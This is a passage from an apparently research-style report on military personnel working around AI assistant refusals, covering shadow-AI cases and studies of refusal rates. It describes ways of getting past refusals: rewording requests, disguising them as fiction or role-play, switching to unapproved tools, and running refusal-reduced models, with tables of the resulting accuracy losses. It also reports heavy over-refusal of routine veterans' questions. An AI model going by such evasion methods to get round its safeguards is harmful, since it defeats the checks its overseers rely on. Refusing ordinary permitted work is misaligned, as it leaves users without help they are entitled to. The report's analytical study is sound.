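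A civilian found the dish on 18 August while installing an authorised satellite system nearby. The captain did not learn of it for another six days, and Marrero and another chief falsified the usage records to suggest they had used the network only in port. Marrero confessed on 26 August. A court-martial convicted her the following March and reduced her in rank. The other chiefs received administrative punishment.

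Investigators found that the network had not compromised the ship or its operations, KPBS reports, but they still judged the risk serious. Marrero could hardly claim ignorance, since she had a background in Navy intelligence and a degree with a concentration in information security. The connection also served little operational purpose, as the chiefs used it to text home, check sports scores and stream films. Marrero said it was for morale, which the investigators doubted because she had kept it from everyone below the rank of chief.

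### Would an officer do the same with an AI assistant?

The obstacles that nurses, Army officers and the Manchester's chiefs faced stayed the same however they asked. A smudged wristband fails for every nurse, and 297 days will not fit into 256. An AI refusal is less firm. It depends partly on chance, as the resends in WildChat show, and partly on wording, which can have a large and sometimes unexpected effect. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) found that eight models refused 52% of requests to carry out some piece of misconduct, but 88% when the requests were reworded as questions about whether the misconduct was acceptable. Framing a request as improving a document was associated with a refusal rate 7 points lower.

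This makes retrying the obvious first step. It takes seconds and keeps the officer on the approved platform. If each new conversation had an independent 28% chance of success, three would give the officer a 63% chance of getting an answer. But real attempts are not independent, because models refuse some prompts nearly every time. GPT-5.2 refused about 95% of the veterans' questions, so resending one unchanged would seldom help. The officer would then have to explain the request better, disguise it, choose another model or stop.

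Stopping after a refusal is also more realistic here than in the other cases. The nurse must still give the drug and the company commander must still submit the report, but our officer can usually read the stack of reports and write the summary by hand. The main drawback is that this takes longer, which matters little on a quiet afternoon but a lot the night before a patrol.

Military discipline probably deters some workarounds more than others. Using a private chatbot for official material may break an order and bring penalties, while rewording a prompt breaks no obvious rule. Discipline should therefore push people away from unapproved tools and towards rewording or disguising their requests, though no study has tested this. Deterrence also has limits, since on the Manchester the people who broke the rule were the ones responsible for enforcing it. The Army's experience suggests that where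 people cannot safely report that a requirement is unworkable, strict enforcement may make reports look better without improving compliance.

Mission pressure, however, encourages people to work around refusals and gives them a justification that the Manchester's chiefs lacked. An officer who believes a summary will keep soldiers alive may feel entitled to get it by any available means.

A workaround with AI would also be harder to spot. The Manchester's network was visible on every phone in range, and it still lasted about four months. A model running offline on a laptop broadcasts nothing, and a reworded prompt on an approved platform looks like ordinary use. The lack of publicly reported cases is therefore weak evidence that military personnel are not working around AI refusals.

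## How much unapproved AI use is there in armed forces?

Members of the US armed forces have used AI tools for official work without approval, and some cases are well documented. Nobody has published a count, and no public account describes anyone doing so because an AI tool refused a request. Those who gave reasons mostly said their preferred tool was better than the approved one or easier to access.

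### An official warning and an order from Congress

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances and oversees security at defence contractors, issued a bulletin on shadow AI in June 2026. According to the bulletin, shadow AI can get into official work when staff put work material into an outside chatbot or use an unevaluated AI feature in a system the organisation already runs.

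The second route is easy to take by accident. Suppose an update adds a "summarise" button to the program in which our officer reads reports. The officer may click it without knowing that the text goes to an AI model, or whose model it is. This is shadow AI, but it is a workaround only if the officer used the button because an approved tool had refused a request or hindered the work.

The agency attributed both routes to well-meaning staff who want to be more productive. That fits the other evidence, though the bulletin was a warning and did not measure how many people do this or why. Its figures for the cost of shadow AI came from an industry survey, so they are weak evidence of losses in armed forces.

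Congress has separately ordered the Pentagon to look into unapproved AI use, as NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* points out. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence law enacted in December 2025, gave the secretary of defence until 31 August 2026 to send the two armed services committees a report on the security of the department's AI. The report had to assess the risks from "authorized and unauthorized artificial intelligence software", including models from foreign countries of concern.

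No public version of that report seems to have appeared, and the law does not require one. Even the confidential version may not include a count of users, because Congress asked for an assessment of risks and did not ask how many people use unauthorised software or why.

### DeepSeek on Pentagon computers

The clearest case of unapproved use involves DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became hugely popular in January 2025. *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried in The Star, cites a defence official and another person familiar with the matter. They said Defense Department employees had connected their work computers to DeepSeek's servers in China for at least two days before the department's network agency moved to block the site. Some employees could still reach it the day after. Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores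 user data in China and handles it under Chinese law.

Military personnel had also begun downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code to their workstations in autumn 2024. Security teams saw the downloads at the time but raised no concern because the connection to China was unclear to them. Some of the services began to search individual machines for code from Chinese chatbots and remove it, but only after the January surge.

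In February 2025 Senator Ted Budd (2025) and three colleagues wrote to the department to ask how many employees had connected to DeepSeek and what it had done about them. When Bloomberg published its story, the department's IT experts were still trying to work out how much employees had used DeepSeek in a browser. The senators also cited a 2023 advisory on mobile apps by the department's inspector general, and suggested that misuse of apps on work devices might go beyond isolated incidents.

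None of these accounts includes the employees' reasons for using DeepSeek. Curiosity explains the timing better than a sudden wave of refusals would, because the burst of use came in the same days that DeepSeek reached the top of Apple's download chart and technology executives were publicly praising it. R1's later results on the veterans' questions do suggest that DeepSeek would have been a sensible choice for someone tired of refusals.

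### Approval depends on the service and the date

That same week, other personnel were using DeepSeek with permission. Ask Sage, an authorised platform, offered the model without connecting users directly to Chinese servers. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, told Bloomberg that thousands of department personnel used DeepSeek through the platform. Chaillan had a commercial interest in the platform, which is a reason to treat his figure with some caution.

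By the end of the year, Congress had used the same defence law to bar the department from using DeepSeek's systems unless the secretary grants a waiver for purposes such as research or counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). An analyst who had used DeepSeek through Ask Sage in January 2025 would presumably have needed a waiver to do the same work a year later.

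The services also had different AI policies. When the DeepSeek story broke, the Navy already had guidance against using open-source AI for official work. The Air Force had no rule specific to DeepSeek but required approval before anyone put sensitive information into a commercial system. The Army had discouraged outright bans and urged its commands to write their own rules.

The services also disagreed about the military's own chatbots. The Air Force launched NIPRGPT for unclassified work in June 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports that the Army blocked it from Army networks in April 2025, citing cybersecurity and data handling. For most of 2025, airmen could use the tool openly while soldiers could not reach it from an Army network.

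In June 2025, after the Department of Homeland Security, its parent department, issued a new policy, the Coast Guard limited its members to three federal AI tools for work. Murray (2025), in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, told them they could no longer use commercial tools such as ChatGPT. A member who kept using ChatGPT for work would therefore count as an unapproved user only after the change.

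### Public chatbots for routine paperwork

Air Force leaders introduced NIPRGPT partly because they feared that troops would otherwise put sensitive data into unauthorised tools. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Eyes More Uses for AI* quotes two officers who discussed the issue at a conference in May 2025, nearly a year after NIPRGPT launched. Colonel John Picklesimer, who commanded an Air Force cyber wing, said that NIPRGPT was what his people were allowed to use day to day. Colonel Heath Giesecke of the Army said that one of the Army's priorities was to "make sure things aren't being done on personal devices or personal accounts". That priority suggests the Army thought some people were doing this, but neither officer said how common it was.

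DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) comes closest to testimony from the users themselves. Its reporters interviewed service members and officials just over a week after the platform opened. Some sources said that personnel had already been using commercial models for award recommendations, emails, memorandums, performance reviews and orders. One official worried that data had leaked to the companies behind those models. Some of this use may have been permitted under the mix of rules then in force, particularly where the text contained nothing sensitive.

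Some of these people may not have known that an approved tool existed. DefenseScoop's sources said that GenAI.mil was better known than the department's older chatbots because the department had advertised it heavily. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that before GenAI.mil launched, it had not been clear where to go for AI or what one could use it for, and that "the rules were unclear" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

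The people interviewed had many complaints about GenAI.mil. One defence official said that colleagues were furious because it could do less than NIPRGPT, and called its default use of stored web pages "catastrophic for accuracy". A reservist found that its training plans lacked doctrinal terms and contained some generic filler. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force had decided not to use it until someone told him exactly what it was for. Nobody in the article complained of a refusal. The closest remark came from a defence official who said that what mattered in comparing models was how much they editorialised.

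Tyler Saltsman, the founder of EdgeRunner AI, also told DefenseScoop that he had heard worries across the services about unknown training data, leaks through prompts and confident wrong answers. Refusals were not among the worries he reported, though his company's interest in them gave him more reason than most to bring them up.

The lack of reported refusals is only modest evidence that they were rare. The platform had been open for only days, its users were mostly doing administrative work, and models seldom have grounds to refuse to help with a performance review. Analysts who study roadside bombs might have told reporters something different.

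No service member, wargamer or military analyst appears to have publicly described rewording a refused request or switching tools because of a refusal. The unnamed official who told Vincent about paying privately for Claude cited its features and speed, not refusals.

### ChatGPT at CISA and the reluctance to give up Claude

Two widely reported cases sometimes taken as shadow AI in government did not arise from refusals, and neither is a clear example of unapproved use.

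One case took place at a civilian body, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks from attack. CISA blocks ChatGPT by default, but its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, used the public version for work in the summer of 2025. He had a temporary exception to the block, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026). Politico later reported that he had uploaded sensitive contracting documents. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, the agency called the use "short-term and limited" and said some other employees had received the same exception.

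If the agency's account is right, Gottumukkala had permission to use the tool, but it is unclear whether that permission covered those documents. Senator Charles Grassley (2026) asked Gottumukkala in a letter what the exception covered, what guidance came with it, which files had gone to OpenAI and why he had wanted ChatGPT. The case shows that an organisation can approve a tool and still lose control of what people put into it, which a count of unapproved tools would miss.

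In the other case, the Pentagon barred Claude in March 2026 after its dispute with Anthropic and allowed six months to phase the model out. A Reuters report carried by Air Force Times that month found staff and contractors reluctant to comply. Some were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows, or series of automated tasks. Developers did not want to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Others expected the Pentagon and Anthropic to settle and saw little point in moving everything twice.

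They also thought Claude was better. One contractor called it the best model and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Nobody Reuters quoted gave fewer refusals as a reason for preferring Claude, though that could conceivably have been part of the attraction.

In March the six months had just begun, so people who were slow to replace Claude were delaying an order but were not yet using an unapproved tool. Their use would have become unapproved if it had continued past the deadline without an exemption.

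The Reuters report also contains rare direct evidence of how discipline affects the choice of AI tools. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", even though they thought the change wasteful. Some had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. So at least some people who lose an AI tool they like will do the job the slow way, as our officer could after a refusal, rather than look for a way around the rule. But these staff had unusually strong reasons to obey, because the order came from the top and the dispute was in the news. An officer alone with a refused prompt is under less scrutiny.

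### Canada's warning and a civilian survey

Canada's Department of National Defence also warns staff, in *Artificial Intelligence at your fingertips* (2025), to consider the risks before they enter any information into a generative AI tool. Even details that seem insignificant may be stored, it says, and hostile actors could combine them into something useful. That applies to the officer who removes unit names before pasting reports into a private chatbot. Like the American bulletin, the warning shows that officials think the risk is real, but not how often people take it.

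The American cases are a poor guide to the armed forces of Britain, China, Ukraine or Israel, or to NATO's own staff. Each has its own approved tools and rules, and a force at war may tolerate unapproved use that the Pentagon would punish.

In a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey of civilian professionals, 34% across industries and about 27% in government admitted to using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned. If 27% of the Pentagon's workforce of about three million used such tools, that would be about 800,000 people.

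The civilian figure is too unreliable to use as an estimate for armed forces. Military networks block many outside sites, and service members can face punishment that a civilian official would not, so the military share should be lower. But some respondents probably did not admit to unapproved use, which would make the figure too low. The survey question also counts someone who once tried a chatbot on a memo the same as someone who uses one every day. There seems to be no published survey of a military workforce that could replace the civilian figure.

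### Why the share caused by refusals is unknown

Even the figures for approved use differ widely. Michael said that the department had just 80,000 AI users in December 2025, before GenAI.mil became widely used. That same month, an Air Force spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that 700,000 personnel across the Pentagon had used NIPRGPT alone. Both could be true if Michael meant people active at the time and the spokesperson meant everyone who had ever tried the chatbot. Each also had a reason to prefer their way of counting, since a low starting point makes GenAI.mil's growth look faster and a high total makes NIPRGPT look successful.

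Official inventories don't measure unapproved AI use. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, cites a count of 378 AI "use cases" that the Pentagon had reported by February. A use case is a specific scenario in which the department uses AI, such as detecting objects in images, so the list would not include an officer's private subscription. GAO noted in a separate review of generative AI that the Pentagon is also exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other federal agencies must submit.

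Asking people directly is unreliable because they hide what is forbidden. Most of those who spoke to DefenseScoop about GenAI.mil, a tool they were under orders to use, asked for anonymity because they did not have permission to talk to the press. They would have more to fear from a questionnaire about tools they were not supposed to use, particularly one from their own employer. Someone who clicked a "summarise" button that had not been evaluated may also not realise that they used unapproved AI.

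Hidden use therefore tends to come out by accident or through outside pressure. The network on USS Manchester lasted until a civilian installer came across the dish by chance. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reviewed the rules on sharing sensitive information through non-government messaging apps after the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked it to. They made the request in March 2025, days after a journalist revealed that senior officials had mistakenly added him to a Signal chat about air strikes. The review also drew on seven of the office's own reports going back to 2021, so the office had been dealing with similar problems for years before the Signal chat became a scandal.

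Logs may avoid the problem of people not reporting their use honestly, but each covers only part of what happened. GenAI.mil can record a prompt and the refusal that followed, but not what the officer then typed into a chatbot on a personal phone. A log of traffic on the department's network also misses what happens on the phone, though it may show that a work computer connected to an outside chatbot, as with DeepSeek. The security teams also have to know what to look for, and in autumn 2024 they did not.

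Even a complete list of everyone who used an outside tool would not show why they used it. To work out what share of this use refusals caused, an investigator would have to match each outside session with an earlier refusal on the same task, then judge whether the person would have used the outside tool anyway. The approved platform's log ends with the refusal whether the officer then moves to a private chatbot or does the task by hand, so it cannot show which happened.

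The documented motives suggest that refusals account for a small part of unapproved use, because most of the known use is paperwork that models have little reason to decline. The share could be much larger among people who work on weapons, terrorism or cyberattacks. These people may also be the least likely to talk about their unapproved use, because revealing it would do the most damage.

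## Are answers obtained through a workaround as reliable as tested ones?

An answer obtained through a workaround may be as accurate as one from the approved system, or even more accurate, but the approved system's test results are weaker evidence that the answer is correct. How much weaker depends on what the workaround changed. Nobody appears to have measured the accuracy of answers that military personnel got by working around a refusal. The available evidence comes from laboratory tests, mostly of small or older models on civilian questions.

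### What a test result covers

Suppose the department tests an assistant by giving it a few hundred staff questions and counting the mistakes. The result applies to the model version they tested, and an update from the supplier could change it. The result also depends on the system prompt, the filter and any reference documents the assistant could consult, such as field manuals. The same model may do much worse with out-of-date manuals.

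The interface also matters because it determines how much text a user can attach and which settings are available. A single setting can change results substantially, as Grok's reasoning mode did on the veterans' questions.

A test result covers only the range of inputs that the testers tried. An assistant that did well on questions about leave policy could still summarize bomb-making tactics poorly.

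The four workarounds change different parts of this arrangement.

| Workaround | Model version | System prompt and filter | Reference documents and interface | Range of inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording the request | Same | Same | Same | Probably still within the tested range |
| Role-play or other disguise | Same | Same | Same | Probably outside it |
| Moving to an unapproved tool | Usually different | Different | Different | Same, if the user asks the same question |
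| Running an open-weight or refusal-reduced model | Different | The user's own, if any | The user's own | Same, if the user asks the same question |

When a user disguises a question as a request for a thriller scene, test results are a poor guide to the answer's accuracy, because testers are unlikely to have asked a staff assistant for such scenes. The disguise looks like a small change because the software stays the same.

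The officer can ask an unapproved tool exactly what the testers asked, but it is a different system from the one they tested. It may have good test results published by its maker or by outside researchers. It may also be the better tool, as the contractor who preferred Claude to Grok believed, but the department's tests can't show whether it is, because they didn't cover it. Strictly speaking, an officer who switches from Gemini to Grok on GenAI.mil also needs a separate test result, even though the switch is ordinary use.

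### How a clean test can miss disguised prompts

In a hypothetical example, testers give an assistant 300 prompts representative of honest staff work and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of 300 clean answers would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but only for prompts of that kind.

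Now suppose that a tenth of real use consists of disguised prompts, and that 15% of the answers to them contain a serious error. The upper bound for all use becomes:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4%

In 10,000 answers, that allows up to 240 serious errors instead of 100. The test would not reveal the problem because none of its 300 prompts was disguised, and adding 3,000 more honest prompts wouldn't help.

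Drawing the 300 prompts at random from real use would help a lot. About 30 of them would be disguised, and the chance that all 30 answers were free of serious errors would be under 1%. However, the testers would also have to know what each user really wanted. A tester who grades a thriller scene as fiction may find nothing wrong with it, even if the officer who requested it is about to copy an invented detail into a briefing.

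### Honest rewording

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates two kinds of instability. A model's answers may vary when someone reruns the same prompt, or when someone changes details that shouldn't matter. If a model is unstable, a benchmark cannot predict its behaviour even within the test setting.

A model's accuracy can vary widely with the format of the prompt. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested models on 2,365 school science questions in 32 formats, and one very small model's accuracy ranged over 26 percentage points. Wording accounted for only about a fifth of that variation, and most of the rest came from the number of worked examples in the prompt. Military personnel would not choose so small a model for staff work, but the paper found that accurate models can be unstable too.

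In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and changed the text around each question. Depending on the model and the prompt, about 4% to 14% of the answers became wrong. After an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", a model changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, which may explain some of the errors. The study tested three small models from 2023 and 2024.

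Questions with a built-in assumption cause more trouble. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on cases from law, medicine, finance and robotics, asking about each in many ways. In an example from the paper, a model answers yes to "Is this a courts question?" and yes again when asked to confirm that it is not one. Models with high average accuracy could still have almost no cases for which they answered every phrasing correctly. That standard is severe, since a single case can have more than 50 variants. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of 54 variants correctly would get them all right only about 6% of the time.

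*This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) found that slanted questions about medical treatments produced less consistent answers, while replacing technical terms with plain language made no significant difference. If this carries over to staff work, an officer can safely write "roadside bomb" instead of an acronym. Asking the model to confirm that an enemy group has changed its tactics is riskier, because the answer may follow the assumption in the question instead of the reports.

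There is also evidence that honest context improves answers. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six models on factual questions preceded by a description of the user. On a set of biomedical questions, a description that suited the question raised accuracy for five of the six models. DeepSeek R1 improved from 45.1% to 47.8%, and Claude 3 Sonnet from 40.2% to 47.6%. The gains were smaller or absent on the other four sets of questions, and claiming greater authority did not reliably help.

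An officer who adds that the summary is for a force-protection briefing gives the model relevant context, so the reworded prompt may get a better answer than the original would have if the model had accepted it. People also often reword prompts that were never refused, and a test result that held for only one wording would be of little use to them either.

### False identities, assigned roles and fiction

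Research on jailbreaking has found that manipulated prompts can lead models to give incorrect answers as well as harmful ones. Studies of ordinary role-play give a better idea of how large this effect is, although their prompts were not designed to get around refusals. The effect seems to depend on whether the user claims a false identity, gives the model a role or asks for a story.

A false identity resembles the irrelevant user descriptions that Akpinar and colleagues also tested. With these descriptions, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on the biomedical questions fell from 40.2% to 18.1%. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 53.2% to 44.1%, and its accuracy barely changed on another set of factual questions. In many of the failures, the models did not give a false answer but said that they lacked the knowledge or that the question had nothing to do with the user. One model declined to name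 Greece as the country whose parliament is the Vouli because the user was supposedly a safecracker. An officer would notice a reply like that, so the fall in accuracy overstates the risk of being misled.

When the researchers used a simple system prompt to tell the models to act as objective question-answering assistants, the average answers on several tests depended less on who was supposedly asking. The figures above already include that instruction. On one set of factual questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's relative change in accuracy was 22.1% without it and 0.3% with it. An officer who switches to a private chatbot may lose a system prompt that was making the answers more reliable.

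Giving the model a character to play can also cause errors. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models who was US president at various times. All four answered perfectly when asked plainly. When told to play one of 100 historical figures, three of them gave wrong answers about 8% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed. Accuracy fell not only when a character such as Marilyn Monroe had to name a president who took office after her death, but also when the models played living people. Using 8% as the serious-error rate for disguised prompts in the earlier illustration would lower the overall bound from 2.4% to 1.7%.

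People often assign a model an expert role in the hope of getting better answers, but the results are mixed. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that expert roles improved writing and formatting but made answers less accurate. On a general-knowledge test, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short role description and to 66.3% with a long one. In one case, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it badly wrong when playing a mathematician.

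Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, used the same knowledge test on other models and found that larger ones tended to benefit. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 improved from 84.1% to 85.6% overall but did worse in 14 of the 57 subjects. The damage Hu and colleagues found may therefore be smaller in the much larger models on GenAI.mil, but a good average score wouldn't guarantee a good answer on the officer's subject.

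*The Persona Paradox* (2026) found a similar split in medicine. Giving a model a medical role improved its performance in urgent cases but cut its accuracy by about 10 points in primary care.

A role can also make an answer sound more expert without making it more accurate. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini, with and without expert roles, and had another model score the replies out of five. With the most carefully matched roles, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy from 4.05 to 4.01. The overall average changed by less than 0.01, which hid the shifts in expertise and clarity. The scores come from a single model, but the same appearance of expertise could easily impress a hurried officer.

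Some models lose more accuracy than others when they play a role. *FURINA* (2025), a role-playing benchmark, found that strong role-players such as DeepSeek R1 often became less reliable, while GPT-4o was more reliable but weaker at role-play. Since DeepSeek R1 also led the general-purpose models on the veterans' questions, the model most likely to help with a refused request may not be the safest one to assign a role.

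Asking a model for an openly fictional story may harm reliability less than asking it to play a role. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model's internal representation of which statements are factual shifted a great deal over role-play conversations, but much less after the model wrote a clearly fictional story. However, the comparison used only two stories, and a shift in the representation does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

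Some evidence points the other way. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that models act on false facts in a prompt more often when a narrative presents them. The researchers had trained these models to accept such facts, so an ordinary assistant may be harder to mislead. Still, a cover story gives the model several invented facts, and some could appear in the answer.

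None of these experiments checked whether the real-world details were accurate when a user disguised a request as fiction. The main worry with such answers is that the model may invent plausible details, as it would for a thriller.

The danger is smaller when the officer has the source reports. Most of the studies above tested what models could recall without documents, whereas our officer wants a summary of a stack of reports and can check it against them. But checking every detail takes time, and the officer used the assistant to save time.

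### What it costs to make a model refuse less

FitzGerald and colleagues altered their own military model, EdgeRunner 20B, to refuse less and measured how its accuracy changed. The original answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions. The table shows three altered versions, with changes in test scores relative to the original. A relative loss of 13% would lower a score of 60 to about 52.

| Veterans' questions answered | Average of ten military tests | Human resources | C-130 transport aircraft | Cyber | Truthfulness | School maths |
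| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −4.0% | −3.6% | −1.2% | −13.0% | +0.3% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −11.5% | −16.2% | −0.5% | −13.9% | +0.6% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −28.0% | −24.0% | −4.0% | −17.3% | +0.8% |

The first version answered 23 times as many of the veterans' questions, with an average loss of 2% on military tasks. That seems like a good tradeoff, except that it lost 13% on the truthfulness test, which asks about popular misconceptions. Questions about folk remedies rarely come up in military work, but a model that is more likely to repeat common false beliefs could also mislead an analyst.

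Higher answer rates came with much larger losses on the military tests. When the model answered 93.1% of the veterans' questions, its average loss on those tests was 14.3%, which the team considers unacceptable. Altering the model further made both results worse, and the most heavily altered version lost 34.2% on the military tests and answered only 82.7% of the veterans' questions.

An average can hide a large loss on one test. If one score in ten falls by 20% and the others stay the same, the average loss is only 2%. In the version that answered 79.6% of the veterans' questions, the human resources and C-130 tests accounted for more than half of the total loss. The other eight tests fell by about 2.6% on average. Someone maintaining a C-130 would be using a model whose loss on the relevant test was more than three times the average.

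The choice of test matters just as much. These versions showed no damage on school maths, and their scores for following instructions went up. Users might not notice a problem either. When the team looked at questions that a heavily altered version had started to get wrong, its reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often.

The largest losses are among the least certain, because no military expert had reviewed the questions on human resources or the C-130. On the three tests that experts wrote, the version with a 93.1% answer rate lost between 4.0% and 12.7%. Some of the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance. Large losses also serve EdgeRunner's commercial interest, since they support its case for building military models from scratch. Even so, the losses grew fairly steadily as the alterations became stronger, which is hard to explain by chance.

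An officer who downloads a refusal-reduced model can't assume that it has the same weaknesses as the one in the table. The team also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 12B that someone else had released. It answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8% before the alteration, but its scores on general tests fell by an average of 12.3%. Its score on difficult science questions fell by 27.8%, and its score on school maths, which had held up in every altered version of EdgeRunner's model, fell by 18.2%.

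A more basic gap in this evidence is that nobody has published how accurate a refusal-reduced model is on the questions the original refused, which are the ones an officer would turn to it for. The team did not check whether the answers to the veterans' questions were right, and the military tests covered other questions.

A refusal-reduced model could still be the sensible choice if the loss of accuracy is small and the alternative is no answer, especially when the officer can check the result. The department could measure that loss on the tasks it cares about before approving such a model, but someone running one on a personal laptop is unlikely to do so.

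### How well tested is the approved model?

The comparison so far has assumed that the approved assistant was well tested. There seems to be no public test report for the versions on GenAI.mil, and approval for a network doesn't by itself show that an assistant's answers are accurate. If the testing was limited, the argument that the officer is giving up a tested answer for an untested one is weaker, though the private assistant would be no more accurate.

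The Pentagon has also cut the office that oversees its operational testing, which checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* notes that 106 of the 126 posts were then filled. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions and estimated the changes would save $300 million a year.

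GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors they had to take on more programmes, some in areas they didn't know well, and thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. The office has since recovered slightly. By January 2026, the posts in GAO's breakdown added up to 45, and the cyber assessment team had regained nine of its original ten.

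The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new equipment. Staff worried that the services could use that route to avoid legally required tests.

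These cuts are only indirect evidence about chat assistants. The office oversees weapons programmes, and none of these accounts mentions GenAI.mil, so they do not show that the cuts reduced testing of the assistants. But the department has fewer independent testers available if it wants a second opinion on them.

The public can also see less of the office's work. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress complained that all of the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. They asked the department to put them back.

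## How do workarounds undermine configuration control?

A good test result is useful only while people use the tested system, and configuration control is how an organisation keeps track of whether they do. Workarounds undermine it to very different degrees. An officer who rewords one prompt changes nothing that the department tracks, while a unit that runs its own downloaded model has left the approved system. No public account traces a configuration problem in an armed force to a workaround after a refusal, so the argument that workarounds cause harm is inferred from how the rules and the software work.

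### Baselines and authorisations

The idea is easiest to see with hardware. Suppose a mechanic finds that a different brand of brake pad lasts longer and fits it to six of a unit's trucks without recording the change. The trucks may stop better. But the next mechanic will order the old pads, and if the manufacturer recalls the new ones, nobody will know which six trucks to check.

The Defense Standardization Program divides configuration management, which includes configuration control, into five functions. Planning settles who decides what. Identification lists the parts and sets the baseline, which here is a truck with the old pads. Under change management, the mechanic proposes the new pads, an engineer works out what else they affect, and someone with authority approves or rejects them. Status accounting keeps a running record of which trucks have which pads. In an audit, someone inspects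 the trucks to check whether the record is correct.

The latest edition of the Department of Defense's handbook, MIL-HDBK-61, *Configuration Management Guidance*, is for guidance only. For computer systems, the more important text is NIST Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for US federal systems. Its configuration controls follow much the same steps. An organisation records a baseline, assesses the security impact of a change before making it, keeps an inventory of components and sets rules for software that users install themselves. It also decides which types of change to control, so it can include or exclude prompts.

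The official who signs an authorisation to operate accepts the risk of running a specified system, so the authorisation depends on the baseline. The people who run the system can assess a small change and continue under the same authorisation, but a large change may require the official to decide again. If nobody reports a change, the official can't tell whether the authorisation still covers the system people are using.

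### Which parts of an assistant are under control?

The full baseline for GenAI.mil does not appear to be public. The table shows what an organisation would normally control in such a system.

| Part | Who changes it | Normally in the baseline? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version and settings | Supplier and platform administrators | Yes |
| System prompt | Supplier and platform administrators | Yes |
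| Runtime filter | Supplier and platform administrators | Yes |
| Shared reference documents | Platform administrators | Usually |
| Standing instructions in a user-built agent | Any user | Unclear |
| A single prompt | Any user | No |

Official changes to these parts can be large. In June 2026, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) began moving the contents of GAMECHANGER, a search tool with more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil. An officer who asked the same policy question before and after the move might get different answers from the same model. The change was at least visible, because an identifiable office made it and announced the date.

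No published Department of Defense rule appears to treat users' prompts as a controlled part of a system. The Army's policy on generative AI puts most of the duties on developers and system owners. Cooper (2026) reports in *Army CIO Leonel Garciga Releases Policy Guidance for Generative AI Software* that developers must document their training data, test the software in controlled environments and make sure it is authorised to run on the department's network. Users must apply a risk assessment framework, but Cooper mentions no duty to have prompts approved. The department's manual on operational testing applies to whole AI-enabled systems, and its testing guidebook (Department of Defense, 2025) calls for continuing evaluation as developers refine a model.

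This division makes sense for ordinary software. Configuration control covers the version of Excel on a government computer but not the numbers a clerk types into it. A prompt is harder to place because it works partly as data and partly as a program. "Summarise these reports" and "summarise these reports, treating unconfirmed sightings as confirmed" put the same reports through the same model but could produce very different briefings. The Pentagon's test office warns in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that machine-learning systems often change chaotically when the input changes slightly, but it raises this as a difficulty for testers, not as a reason to control what users type.

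### Stricter rules for weapons, faster changes elsewhere

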